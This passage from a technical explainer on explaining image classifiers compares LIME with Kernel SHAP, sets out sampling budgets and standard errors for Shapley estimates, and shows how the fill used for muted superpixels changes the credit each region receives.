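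The coin flips make an even bigger difference than the weights. With 50 regions, they almost always leave about half of them visible:

| Sampled masks, 50 regions | Drawn by the Shapley kernel | Drawn by LIME |
|---|---|---|
| One region visible or one muted | 23% | 1 in 11 trillion |
| At most five visible | 27% | 2 in a billion |
| 18 to 32 visible | 14% | 97% |

LIME's weights favour masks close to the original image, but they can't favour masks that the coin flips never produce.

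LIME also doesn't force its fit to match the base value or the full output, so its coefficients need not sum to the difference between them. The ridge penalty moves the result slightly further from Shapley values. With 1,000 masks, 50 regions and the default penalty, it should shrink the coefficients by only about 1%. Lundberg and Lee mainly object that LIME's weights and penalty are rules of thumb, so its coefficients lack the correct total, consistency, or both. Covert and colleagues add that with an arbitrary kernel, a region that never affects the output can receive a nonzero coefficient, which can't happen with the Shapley kernel.

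### What LIME's coefficients measure instead

Garreau and Mardaoui proved that, without the ridge penalty, LIME's coefficients approach fixed values as the number of masks grows, and gave a formula for those values. The proof is little help in estimating how many masks are enough, because its bound grows with the seventh power of the number of regions and contains a factor of $e^{4/\nu^2}$, which is about $6 \times 10^{27}$ at the default width.

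The formula becomes much simpler when the kernel is very wide, so that all masks count equally. Each coefficient is the average output over masks that show the region minus the average over masks that mute it. A Shapley value is also a difference between two averages, which led Lundberg and Lee to look for a regression. But Shapley's averages give the same total weight to each possible number of visible regions, whereas LIME weights every mask equally, so its averages mostly reflect masks that mute about half the regions.

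With an infinitely wide kernel, LIME's version gives the Banzhaf value from game theory, which is a region's average effect when all coalitions of the other regions are equally likely. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) compared this value numerically with the result at LIME's default kernel widths for 10, 15, 20 and 25 features and found almost no difference.

How much this matters depends on how the regions interact. Garreau and Mardaoui showed that for a classifier whose output is a weighted sum of pixel values, LIME multiplies each pixel's weight by the difference between its original value and the fill, and credits each region with the sum over its pixels. The Shapley value is the same, because the region changes the output by that amount whichever other regions are present. Banzhaf and Shapley values also agree when regions interact only in pairs, as in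 the dog example, but they differ when an interaction involves three or more regions at once.

Garreau and Mardaoui's other test case is a detector that outputs 1 if all the pixels of some shape are bright and 0 otherwise. If the shape lies inside one superpixel, LIME gives that superpixel a coefficient of 1 and the others 0. If it spans $p$ superpixels, each gets about $1/2^{p-1}$ when the kernel is wide. In their experiments on a handwritten digit, with 1,000 masks and a black fill, LIME's coefficients matched the theory. The Shapley value splits the output equally, so each superpixel gets $1/p$:

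| Superpixels the shape spans | LIME, each | LIME, total | Shapley, each | Shapley, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

Both methods pick out the right superpixels in this idealised case. But when ten are needed together, coin flips rarely leave all ten visible, so LIME's scores are so small that sampling noise could easily hide them.

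Real networks are not simple sums either. Garreau and Mardaoui compared LIME with integrated gradients, a method that averages a network's gradients along a straight path between the filled image and the original. For a roughly linear network, the two should select the same regions. They measured overlap as the number of regions in both methods' top five divided by the number in either. The overlap was 0.99 for a network with a single hidden layer on small CIFAR-10 images, but only 0.35 for the much deeper InceptionV3 on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Choosing at random would give about 0.05. The drop suggests that large classifiers are nonlinear enough for the choice of weights to matter, though it doesn't measure the gap between LIME and Kernel SHAP. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), a forerunner of Lundberg and Lee's paper, compared the two kernels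 directly and found that they divide nonlinear effects quite differently.

### When half-muted images all look the same

*Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2024) examines how randomly muting superpixels can make LIME's maps less informative. In one example, the classifier labels a photograph "hyena" with a probability of 99.46%. With 50 superpixels, the outputs for the masked images vary enough for LIME to pick out the important regions. As the number rises to 200, the outputs become more similar and the coefficients become small and nearly uniform. If muting half the image at random almost always destroys the prediction, the regression has hardly any variation to explain.

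LIME mostly draws masks that mute about half the superpixels. Individually, these masks have the least weight in the Shapley formula, but there are so many of them that together they count as much as the masks of any other size. LIME's problem is that it draws almost no masks of other sizes.

The proposed remedy is to draw a visibility rate between 0 and 1 for each mask, then show each region with that probability, which makes every number of visible regions equally likely. On 150 ImageNet photographs, each with 50 to 200 superpixels and 1,000 masks per run, this sampling produced a wider range of outputs and more varied coefficients than standard LIME.

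Neither measure shows that the new maps are more accurate. The outputs cover a wider range almost by design, and noise can also make the coefficients vary more. The published method multiplies each mask's weight by an adjustment factor to undo the change in sampling. With 50 regions, that factor is more than 10,000 times smaller for a mask with ten visible regions than for one with 25, so the added masks barely influence the fit. Because of this adjustment, the method still estimates LIME's coefficients, not Shapley values.

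Kernel SHAP should be less prone to the flattening because, with 50 regions, just over half of its weight falls on masks that leave at most five regions visible or mute at most five. This is an inference from the kernel, since Rashid and colleagues tested only LIME.

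## How many model evaluations does it take?

An exact calculation runs the classifier on every mask. With 50 regions, this would take about 36,000 years on a computer that classifies 1,000 images a second. Sampling 1,000 masks takes the same computer one second per image, but explaining 50,000 images still takes about 14 hours.

| Regions | Masks | Time at 1,000 images a second |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 512 | half a second |
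| 14 | 16,384 | 16 seconds |
| 16 | 65,536 | 66 seconds |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 17 minutes |
| 30 | 1.1 billion | 12 days |
| 50 | 1.1 quadrillion | 36,000 years |

Up to about 16 regions, a minute of computing gives the exact Shapley values and there is no need to sample.

The regression takes little computation. With $m$ masks and $n$ regions, it needs on the order of $mn^2 + n^3$ operations, which is 2.6 million for 1,000 masks and 50 regions. Fumagalli and colleagues timed several estimators on a vision transformer, a type of image network, and found that running the network took nearly all the time. The number of model evaluations is therefore a good measure of the total running time.

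Lundberg and Lee gave saving model evaluations as one reason for using a regression. The older approach samples how the output changes when a single region joins a coalition. Each evaluation then helps to estimate at most two Shapley values, whereas in a regression every masked image helps to estimate all of them.

Published sample counts are hard to compare because "sample" can mean different things. In Kernel SHAP, a sample is a mask. Czarnecki, Korniak and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value*, used a different method to divide credit among 247 SLIC regions of a brown bear photograph. They used 50,000 samples, each a complete random order of the regions. Because their method also measures how pairs of regions affect each other, one sample works out at roughly 30,000 model evaluations. They report about an hour per 1,000 samples on a supercomputer with Nvidia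 A100 processors, so 50,000 samples would take about two days.

### Where the sampling error comes from

A different random set of masks gives slightly different coefficients. The standard error measures this variation: it is the standard deviation of a region's estimated value over many repeated runs. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, proved that with many masks Kernel SHAP's errors follow a normal distribution, and they gave a formula for its spread. When the masks come from the Shapley kernel, the formula simplifies to

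$$\text{SE}_i \approx \frac{2H}{\sqrt{m}}\,\sqrt{\operatorname{average}\Big[\big(z_i - \tfrac{s}{n}\big)^2\, e(S)^2\Big]}.$$

Here $e(S)$ is the misfit, the classifier's output for a mask minus the regression's prediction. As before, $z_i$ is 1 if region $i$ is visible, $s$ is the number of visible regions, and $H = 1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac{1}{n-1}$, which is about 4.5 for 50 regions.

The standard error falls as $1/\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the number of masks, so halving it takes four times as many masks and cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many.

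The formula also shows that a classifier needs more than the minimum number of masks only when regions interact. If the output is a sum of the regions' separate effects, the misfit is zero for every mask, and the estimate is exact once the masks determine all the coefficients. For 50 regions, that can take as few as 49 masks plus the two end images, one with every region visible and one with every region muted.

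For a rough estimate, suppose the misfit has a typical size $r$ that doesn't depend on the mask. The formula then reduces to $r\sqrt{2H/m}$, or about $3r/\sqrt{m}$ for 50 regions. With a misfit of 0.1 in probability and 1,000 masks, the standard error is about 0.0095. If the values of the 50 regions sum to 0.8, they average only 0.016. With 1,000 masks, we could clearly identify a region worth 0.1 but could not reliably rank regions with values near the average.

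Finer segmentations need more masks for the same relative precision. With 200 regions, the average value drops to 0.004, while the standard error rises slightly, to about $3.4r/\sqrt{m}$. Keeping the same ratio of standard error to average value would take about 21 times as many masks as with 50 regions, if the typical misfit stays the same.

Mayer and Wüthrich tested their formula on a made-up value function with four players, but not on a real model. They repeated the estimate 1,000 times at each of five sample sizes, and the predicted spread matched the observed spread well even at the smallest size, 256 masks.

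### Bias and variance

The standard error describes random scatter, but an estimator can also be biased, meaning that its average over many runs differs from the true value. Kernel SHAP's bias is hard to analyse because the method uses the same masks to estimate both the matrix $A$, which records how often two regions are visible together, and the vector $b$, which records how outputs vary with each region's presence.

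Covert and Lee built an alternative that is easier to analyse. Since the matrix $A$ depends only on the kernel, they calculated it exactly and estimated only $b$. The estimates from this version, called unbiased KernelSHAP, are correct on average at any sample size.

They compared the original and unbiased versions of Kernel SHAP over 250 runs on one prediction by a model that estimates people's income from census data. Most of the error in both came from random variation. The original had almost no bias and far less variance than the unbiased version, so they recommend it.

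In the dog image with a face, a body and a collar, the large-sample standard error of the face's estimated credit is $0.15/\sqrt{m}$ with the original version of Kernel SHAP and $0.83/\sqrt{m}$ with the unbiased one, where $m$ is the number of masks. The unbiased version would need about 32 times as many masks for the same precision.

The unbiased version is noisier because it averages the raw outputs. Suppose a classifier returns 0.9 for every masked image, so that every region's true value is zero. A random set of masks shows some regions more often than others, and these imbalances produce small nonzero estimates in the unbiased version. The original version's regression fits the constant output perfectly and returns zero for every region. In general, the original version's error depends only on the part of the output that a linear model can't fit.

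Mayer and Wüthrich point out that the original version can't strictly be called unbiased, because there is always some chance that the random masks fail to determine the coefficients. This happens, for example, when two regions are visible in exactly the same masks, and the regression then has no single solution. With 1,000 masks and 50 regions, the chance of such a failure is negligible.

### Pairing each mask with its complement

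Covert and Lee also proposed a simple change to the sampling. Whenever a mask is drawn, add its complement, which mutes the visible regions and reveals the muted ones. They counted how many samples each version needed to reach the same accuracy on four datasets, using 100 predictions from each:

| Data and model | Unbiased | Unbiased, paired | Original | Original, paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income, boosted trees | 381 | 129 | 12.7 | 1 |
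| Bank marketing, boosted trees | 176 | 91 | 7.4 | 1 |
| German credit, boosted trees | 17,437 | 422 | 13.7 | 1 |
| Breast cancer subtypes, logistic regression | 90 | 40 | 2.5 | 1 |

Each row gives sample counts relative to the fastest version. Pairing made the original version about nine times faster on average. All four datasets are tables of numbers or categories, so the result doesn't show how large the gain is for images.

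In the dog image, one pair consists of a mask that shows only the face and its complement, which shows the body and collar. Together with the two end images, the pair gives the face's effect when it is added first and when it is added last. The regression assigns the face the average of these two effects, which for this image is its Shapley value. A second pair does the same for the body, and the collar gets the remaining credit. This takes six model evaluations instead of eight.

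Mayer and Wüthrich proved that paired Kernel SHAP gives exact Shapley values when regions interact only in pairs, as they do here, provided the sampled masks are sufficient to determine the regression coefficients uniquely.

Fumagalli and colleagues extended the explanation to all value functions. They proved that paired Kernel SHAP gives the same Shapley values as a larger regression that also has a coefficient for every pair of regions, provided the sample is large enough to fit the larger regression. With 50 regions, the larger regression has 1,275 coefficients, while paired Kernel SHAP fits only 50. With pairing, only interactions among three or more regions still cause sampling error. In their experiments, which included image classifiers, pairing substantially improved Kernel SHAP's accuracy.

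### When pairing can hurt

Pairing doesn't always help the unbiased estimators. Li, Yu and Low (2026), in *Adalina*, proved that it lowers their mean squared error exactly when

$$n\,D\;\mathbb{E}\big[v(S)\,v(N \setminus S)\big] + \lVert\varphi\rVert^2 > 0.$$

The expectation averages the product of a mask's output and its complement's output, and $D$ is a positive constant that depends on how the sampler chooses mask sizes. The last term is the sum of the squared Shapley values after subtracting the equal share that every region gets from the two end images. If the output never changes sign, the condition always holds, so pairing is safe for these estimators when the output is a probability. Class scores and log-odds can be positive for one mask and negative for its complement, and then the condition can fail.

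Suppose, as an extreme case, that the output is +0.5 whenever one particular region is visible and −0.5 whenever it is muted. Each mask and its complement make the same contribution to the unbiased estimate, so the second evaluation adds no information. Pairing therefore doubles the variance for the same number of evaluations.

This example also contradicts a remark in Covert and Lee's appendix that pairing lowers the variance of every Shapley estimate for every value function. Their proof concerns the individual entries of $b$, but each Shapley estimate combines several of them.

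Kernel SHAP would be exact in this example with or without pairing, because the output is linear in the mask. Li and colleagues' condition doesn't cover Kernel SHAP, but Mayer and Wüthrich's formula suggests a similar one, that pairing should help when a mask and its complement tend to have misfits of the same sign. If the misfits are always equal and opposite, pairing should double the variance. In the dog example, the misfit is +0.10 both for the face alone and for the body and collar together. No experiment has directly tested this inference about Kernel SHAP. Given the results so far, pairing is still the sensible default.

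Li and colleagues use the same analysis to build an estimator, also called Adalina, that subtracts the average output before estimating the values. This removes some of the noise from raw outputs, and the estimator's memory use grows only in proportion to the number of regions. They tested it on decision trees, including trees that took single pixels of small images as inputs. For Shapley values, it was sometimes much less accurate than a version of unbiased KernelSHAP that subtracts a straight line from the base value to the full output. Kernel SHAP's regression needs little memory with 50 superpixels, so Adalina has no obvious advantage for superpixel maps.

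### Choosing which masks to draw

Masks can be drawn from a distribution other than the Shapley kernel if the regression weights correct for the difference. In 2025 Christopher Musco and R. Teal Witter proposed drawing masks in proportion to their leverage scores. A leverage score measures how strongly one row of data can influence a regression. For Kernel SHAP, the score of a mask with $s$ of $n$ regions visible is $1/\binom{n}{s}$, so one can sample a mask by choosing a size from 1 to $n-1$ with equal probability, then choosing a random mask of that size.

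| Share of masks drawn, 50 regions | Shapley kernel | Geometric mean | Leverage scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| One region visible or one muted | 23% | 10% | 4% |
| At most five visible | 27% | 17% | 10% |
| 18 to 32 visible | 14% | 22% | 31% |

Leverage sampling draws more images with about half their superpixels visible than sampling by the kernel does. The regression then weights each mask by $1/[s(n-s)]$, up to a constant, so that the estimates still approach the Shapley values.

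Fumagalli and colleagues restate Musco and Witter's guarantee. Choose a tolerance $\epsilon$ and a failure probability $\delta$. If the number of masks is at least some constant times

$$n\log\frac{n}{\delta} + \frac{n}{\epsilon\delta},$$

then with probability $1-\delta$ the fitted model's weighted squared error over all $2^n$ masks is at most $1+\epsilon$ times the smallest possible. The required number of masks grows only slightly faster than the number of regions, even though the total number of masks doubles with each new region.

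The guarantee concerns the quality of the linear fit, but it also implies a bound on the error in the Shapley values. If $r^2$ is the kernel-weighted average of the squared misfit in the exact regression, the squared errors of all the values sum to at most $2H\epsilon r^2$, or about $9\epsilon r^2$ for 50 regions. At the same sample size, the bound is therefore smaller for a classifier that is nearly linear in the regions than for one in which the regions interact strongly.

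For the unbiased estimators, Li and colleagues proved that the best worst-case bound comes from sampling with the geometric mean of the kernel and leverage-score distributions, which picks sizes in proportion to $1/\sqrt{s(n-s)}$. With 50 regions and outputs between 0 and 1, their bound requires about 550,000 masks to be 95% sure that the squared errors, summed over all regions, are less than 0.01, or a typical error of 0.014 per region. The earlier rule of thumb gives about 450 masks for Kernel SHAP at the same precision if the typical misfit is 0.1. The bound is far too cautious for setting a budget because it has to cover the worst possible classifier.

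Random draws also waste evaluations by repeating masks. In a sample of 1,000 drawn from the kernel for 50 regions, about 230 masks have one region visible or one muted. Only 100 such masks are distinct, so well over 100 of those evaluations repeat earlier ones. Fumagalli and colleagues avoid this by sampling without replacement. They also evaluate every mask of a given size when the expected number of draws of that size exceeds the number of such masks. With kernel sampling and 50 regions, 1,000 evaluations are enough to include all 100 masks with one region visible or one muted. Including all 2,450 masks with two visible or two muted takes about 21,000.

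### Fitting interactions as well

Fumagalli and colleagues' method, PolySHAP, reduces the misfit by adding interaction terms to the regression. A term for a group of regions contributes only when the whole group is visible. After fitting, the method divides each group's coefficient equally among its members and adds the shares to their individual coefficients. The same equal division of interactions defines the Shapley value, and the estimates converge to the true values whichever groups the user includes.

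Pairing already covers groups of two, so PolySHAP needs groups of three to improve on paired Kernel SHAP. The number of coefficients then grows quickly, and the sample must contain more masks than coefficients:

| Regions | Coefficients with groups of up to three | All masks |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 129 | 512 |
| 14 | 469 | 16,384 |
| 16 | 696 | 65,536 |
| 50 | 20,875 | 1.1 quadrillion |

For 50 regions, the full version needs at least 21 seconds to explain one image if the classifier processes 1,000 images a second. A user can include just some of the groups of three, but this brought only modest gains in the tests with 60 or more features.

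The experiments covered 15 prediction tasks, with 30 randomly chosen cases each. Four were image tasks, which used a ResNet18 with 14 superpixels or vision transformers with 9 or 16 square patches. These images have few enough regions to run the model on every mask, so the error could be measured against exact Shapley values.

On the nine-patch task, paired Kernel SHAP had a mean squared error of $3.3 \times 10^{-5}$, or a typical error of about 0.006 in the model's output. Permutation sampling, which reveals patches in random orders, had a typical error of about 0.028 with the same number of model evaluations. Adding all groups of three reduced the mean squared error by only 18%, to $2.7 \times 10^{-5}$. On a table of house prices with eight features, the same step reduced it by a factor of more than 100. The difference suggests that the image network's output depends heavily on interactions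 among larger groups of patches, which neither pairing nor groups of three can capture.

The experiments also measured how many of the five most important features each method found. The image and text tasks needed more evaluations than the small tabular tasks for similar results. Covert and Lee's ninefold gain from pairing may therefore be a poor guide to the gain for photographs. With 50 or 200 superpixels, estimates can't be compared with exact values, but they can be compared with the results of a very long run.

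### Using more than one fill

All these counts are based on one model evaluation per mask. This holds if each muted region has a single fixed fill, as in the VGG16 notebook, whose reference data is one row of zeros. For tabular data, SHAP often averages the output over many reference rows. *RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) treats the number of coalitions (masks) and the number of background samples (reference rows) as separate choices. The total number of evaluations is the product of the two, so 1,000 masks with 50 reference rows take 50,000 evaluations.

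The same applies to images if the value function averages the classifier's output over several fills, such as patches from 50 other photographs. Czarnecki and colleagues avoided the extra evaluations by averaging 50 random images into a single fill, which takes one evaluation per mask. This is a different value function, because a nonlinear classifier's output for an average image generally differs from its average output over the separate images.

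Covert and Lee reduce the number of model evaluations by drawing one random reference case for each random mask, instead of running every mask with every case. This adds noise, but the estimates converge to the same values. Only the base value and the full output still need an average over all the cases. They tested this on two methods that explain a model's behaviour over a whole tabular dataset, and it was much faster than averaging for each mask. It should also work for random image fills, although they did not test that.

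### Choosing a budget and reporting the uncertainty

The number of masks needed depends on the classifier, the image and what the user wants to know. Finding the single most important region may take a few hundred, while ranking 50 regions of similar value could take tens of thousands. It is practical to start with a small number of masks and use the standard errors to calculate how many more are needed.

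Covert and Lee propose a stopping rule based on the range of the values. Sampling stops when the largest standard error falls below a chosen fraction $t$ of the gap between the highest and lowest Shapley values:

$$\max_i \text{SE}_i < t\,\big(\max_i \phi_i - \min_i \phi_i\big).$$

They suggest $t = 0.01$. Because the variance falls as $1/m$, the standard errors after $m$ masks also give a forecast of the total number required:

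$$m_{\text{needed}} = m\left(\frac{\max_i \text{SE}_i}{t\,(\max_i \phi_i - \min_i \phi_i)}\right)^2.$$

Suppose that after 1,000 masks the largest standard error is 0.0095 and the values span a range of 0.20. Reaching $t = 0.01$ would take about 22,600 masks, while reaching $t = 0.05$ would take about 900. In Covert and Lee's tests on tabular data, early forecasts tended to be too high and became more accurate as the sample grew.

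There are several ways to get the standard errors:

- Mayer and Wüthrich's formula uses the masks and outputs of a single run and needs no extra evaluations. In its simplified form it applies to masks drawn independently from the kernel. With paired sampling, each pair counts as one observation, with half the difference between its two misfits in place of $e(S)$.
- Covert and Lee's method splits the masks into batches, fits a separate regression to each and measures how much the results vary. The variance for the full sample is the batch variance divided by the number of batches. Each batch needs many more masks than there are regions, so with 50 regions, ten batches of 500 would work much better than 50 batches of 100.
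- Running the whole procedure several times with different random seeds works with any library. The spread between runs is the standard error of one run, and averaging ten runs reduces it by a factor of about three. Ten runs measure the standard error itself only to within about a quarter.

SHAP's feature selection should be off when repeated runs are used to measure uncertainty, because a region that it sets to zero in every run appears to have no uncertainty. The runs must also use different masks, since a fixed random seed produces the same map every time. A correct total is not evidence that the individual values are accurate, because the regression forces them to sum to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$ even with a very small sample.

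For a new image with more than about 16 regions, these steps give a reasonable budget:

1. Choose the segmentation, fill and output before looking at any results.
2. Run 500 pairs of masks, or more if there are well over 50 regions.
3. Calculate the standard errors and decide which difference matters, such as the gap between the second and third regions.
4. Forecast the number of masks that would make the standard error small compared with that difference, and run the rest.
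5. Recalculate the standard errors from the full sample.

The standard error of the difference between two regions' estimates is about 1.4 times that of a single estimate, so a gap of 0.02 is weak evidence of a real difference if each region has a standard error of 0.01. An approximate 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of an estimate. With 50 regions, an average of two or three such intervals will miss the true value, even when the intervals work as intended.

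The published map should come with the number of model evaluations, the sampling method, whether it used pairs, and the largest standard error. A bar chart of the top regions with their intervals shows which differences are real more clearly than the map's colours do. These intervals cover only the uncertainty from the choice of masks, not how the values would change with another fill or segmentation.

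## What does the fill for muted regions do to the result?

The fill is part of the value function, so changing it can change how the regions rank or reverse the sign of a region's credit, even with the same photograph, classifier and regions. Running more masks can't resolve these differences, because they can remain even when the credits are calculated exactly.

### Four colours called "the mean"

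"Mean colour" can refer to at least four different fills:

| Mean of | Which pixels it averages | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| The whole image | Every pixel in the photograph | DIANNA's default |
| Each superpixel | The pixels of the muted region itself | LIME's default |
| The neighbours | The pixels around the muted region | Lundberg and Lee's description of LIME |
| The dataset | The pixels of all the training images | A fill of 0 after normalisation |

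Lundberg and Lee's description of LIME's fill doesn't match LIME's default, and researchers sometimes override that default. For example, *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) uses LIME with up to 150 SLIC superpixels and fills muted regions with the mean colour of the whole image. The phrase "LIME with a mean fill" therefore leaves unclear which pixels are averaged.

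People often fill muted regions with the dataset mean by accident. Many networks expect normalised images, which means subtracting the dataset's mean from each colour channel and dividing by its standard deviation. *Mask What Matters* (2026), a paper on errors in models that combine images and text, explains that black then becomes minus the mean divided by the standard deviation. With the usual ImageNet constants, that is about −2.12 for red, −2.04 for green and −1.80 for blue. A fill of 0, Captum's default, is then the dataset mean, a medium grey, so "zero fill" can mean black or grey.

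### One region, four answers

Take a classifier that simply outputs the average brightness of one region, from 0 for black to 1 for white. The region's Shapley value is its own brightness minus that of the fill. If the region has a brightness of 0.4 and the whole image averages 0.5, the values are:

| Fill | Region's value |
|---|---|
| Black | +0.4 |
| White | −0.6 |
| Mean of the image | −0.1 |
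| Mean of the region | 0 |

All four are correct. Each measures how the classifier's score changes when the region's real content replaces a particular fill, so a positive value always means that the real content gives a higher score than that fill would.

The zero in the last row illustrates a general problem. If muting a region leaves its pixels unchanged, then $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S)$ for every coalition $S$, and the region's Shapley value is exactly zero. A black tyre gets zero with a black fill. When each superpixel is filled with its own mean, every region of a single colour gets zero, even if the classifier relies heavily on that colour.

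Superpixels make this more likely because segmentation algorithms group pixels of similar colour. For a classifier that outputs a weighted sum of pixel values, the own-mean fill gives region $i$ the value

$$\phi_i = \sum_{p \in R_i} w_p\,(x_p - \bar{x}_i),$$

where $R_i$ is the set of pixels in the region, $w_p$ is the weight on pixel $p$, $x_p$ is the pixel's value and $\bar{x}_i$ is the region's mean. Only the variation within the region counts. If all the weights in the region are equal, the sum is zero whatever the region looks like.

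Filling every region with its own mean colour leaves a mosaic of flat colours, which the classifier may still score highly for the original class. The base value is then high, so there is less to divide among the regions.

Suppose the dog's collar in the earlier example is a flat red, and the mosaic alone gives a "dog" probability of 0.6. Restoring the detail of the face adds 0.2 and restoring the body adds 0.1, in either order:

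| | Original fill | Each region's own mean |
|---|---|---|
| Base value | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Face | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Body | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Collar | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Total of the three regions | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Full output | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The classifier depends on the face as much as before. But the mosaic already shows the dog's outline and colours, and that evidence now counts towards the base value, which is not credited to any region.

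Rashid and colleagues used LIME to compare two fills on a photograph that ResNet50 classified as an indigo bunting with a probability of 99.49%. They divided the photograph into 84 superpixels. Most of the masked images still had outputs near the top of the range when each masked superpixel was filled with its own mean color, but the outputs covered the whole range when the fill was black.

Finer segmentation strengthens the effect. In the extreme case of one pixel per region, filling each region with its own mean color changes nothing, so the base value equals the full output and every region gets a value of zero. Running the classifier once on the fully muted image, before running it on the other masks, shows whether the base value is close to the full output. If it is, the region values will sum to almost zero.

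### From a conditional expectation to a single image

Lundberg and Lee's definition of SHAP values doesn't mention a fill. Their value function is a conditional expectation,

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(z) \mid z_S = x_S\big],$$

the average output over all images $z$ that match the photograph $x$ in the visible regions. If only a dog's face is visible, this average covers realistic images that contain exactly that face, each counted according to how common it is. Nobody has a collection of such images, so Lundberg and Lee approximate the average in two steps:

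$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(z) \mid z_S = x_S\big] \;\approx\; \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, z_{\bar S})\big] \;\approx\; f\big(x_S, \mathbb{E}[z_{\bar S}]\big),$$

where $\bar S$ is the set of muted regions.

The first step assumes the muted regions are independent of the visible ones. Their content can then come from any image in the dataset, so the dog's face may appear among pieces of kitchens and beaches. The second step assumes the model is linear, so its output for the average image equals its average output over the separate images. One run of the classifier on the average image then replaces many runs on separate images.

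A small example shows how much each step can change. Imagine a dataset of images with two regions, one black and one white, with both arrangements equally common. The classifier outputs the squared difference in brightness between the regions, which is 1 for every image in the dataset. In the image to explain, A is black and B is white. With B muted, the value function depends on the approximation:

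| Value function | Content of region B | $v(\{A\})$ |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional expectation | White, because A is black | 1 |
| Assuming independence | Black or white, equally often | 0.5 |
| Assuming linearity as well | Medium grey | 0.25 |

With the conditional expectation, the classifier gives 1 for every realistic image, so the base value is already 1 and both regions have a Shapley value of 0. With the grey fill, the base value is 0 and each region gets 0.5.

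Which answer is more useful depends on the question. The grey fill shows that the classifier responds to both regions, while the conditional expectation shows that we learn nothing new about the output from seeing them. A drawback of the conditional expectation is that it can credit a region the classifier ignores if that region helps to predict the content of one the classifier uses.

Both assumptions fail for photographs. The regions aren't independent, because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar and parts of an object appear together. Image networks also aren't linear. In a linear model, pixels wouldn't interact. Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues (2024), in *Knowing Your Nonlinearities*, measured how strongly pairs of pixels interact in vision transformers trained on handwritten digits and small photographs. They found that the interactions follow the shapes of objects. Pixels on an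 object's edge interact more with nearby pixels inside the object than with other nearby pixels.

The common fills are often further from the conditional expectation than this derivation suggests. The last step uses the dataset's mean at each pixel position, whereas the image's mean and the superpixel's mean are calculated from the photograph itself, including the pixels they are supposed to hide.

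### Black squares and crossword puzzles

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) tested how muting affects two kinds of network of similar size. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image. ViT-S is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and turns each into a list of numbers called a token. The researchers removed more and more squares from 10,000 ImageNet photographs, painting them black for the ResNet and deleting their tokens for the transformer, which therefore needed no fill.

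When half the squares were blacked out at random, the ResNet's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. It classified a photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which squares were black. The transformer's predictions stayed spread across the classes.

The ResNet also changed its predictions quickly when Jain and colleagues removed the least relevant squares first. By the time a quarter of the image was black, its new predictions were mostly unrelated in meaning to the original ones. The transformer often kept its original prediction with large parts of the image missing, and when it did change, it tended to choose a related class.

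Jain and colleagues call this distortion missingness bias. It affects any method that mutes regions, because the change in output reflects both the loss of a region's content and the appearance of a black patch.

Next they tested LIME, using the squares as regions and 1,000 masks per image. They made one map for each of eight fill colours, covering every combination of red, green and blue at zero or full strength. For each of the 28 pairs of colours, they measured how many top-ranked squares the two maps shared. The ResNet's maps agreed with each other barely more than random rankings did.

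The transformer's maps agreed perfectly because deleting tokens leaves no fill colour to vary. Deletion removes one arbitrary choice, but it doesn't show that the maps are accurate. The ResNet's maps were compared across very different fills: black, white and fully saturated colours such as pure green and magenta. Maps made with two shades of grey might agree much better.

A third experiment removed the top $k$ squares in a ranking and checked whether the prediction survived. A good ranking should destroy the prediction quickly. Jain and colleagues tried four rankings on each network:

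| Source of the ranking | Effect on ResNet-50 | Effect on ViT-S |
|---|---|---|
| The network's own LIME map | About the same as random | Changed predictions fastest |
| LIME map from a second training run of the same design | About the same as random | Second fastest |
| LIME map from the other network | About the same as random | Little effect |
| Random order | Changed predictions quickly | Little effect |

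The ResNet's LIME maps may have been meaningful despite the tie. The test paints squares black, and if almost any black squares change the prediction, it can't distinguish a good ranking from a bad one. Jain and colleagues attribute the tie mainly to bias in the test.

They then retrained both networks on images with half the squares removed at random. The ResNet now kept its predictions for longer, and its own LIME map beat the other three rankings. The transformer behaved much as before.

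Further experiments found the same bias in other convolutional networks, including a version of VGG-16, the network in the SHAP notebook. It also appeared with a dataset-mean fill, with random colours and with SLIC superpixels. It was weaker with very large squares and when the muted parts were blurred. But people could still roughly identify fully blurred photographs, so a blur can raise the base value as the mosaic does.

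The fill may affect Kernel SHAP more than LIME, because Kernel SHAP gives so much weight to nearly empty images, while LIME mostly mutes about half the regions. This is an inference, since Jain and colleagues didn't test Kernel SHAP. The networks they tested were also trained with only random crops and mirror images, so a current classifier that saw partly covered images in training may react much less to a black patch.

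### An object-detection study that found no difference

In *Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels*, Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2024) concluded that the choice between a zero fill and a blur had no significant effect on their method. The method explains object detectors, which locate objects as well as naming them. It starts from an empty image and repeatedly adds the patch that most improves the detection, or starts from the full image and repeatedly removes the patch whose loss harms it most. The two fills gave nearly identical insertion and deletion scores, which track the output as patches are added or removed in ranked order.

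These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Jain and colleagues compared maps for individual images, while Yamauchi and colleagues compared average scores. Two maps can score equally well while highlighting different patches. The detection study also tested only two fills, neither of them a saturated colour, and its method chooses each patch by testing it with the fill in use, so its choices may adapt to either fill. The study shows that a method can perform equally well on average with two fills, which leaves open whether one image's Kernel SHAP map would change with the fill.

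### Newer tests of simple fills

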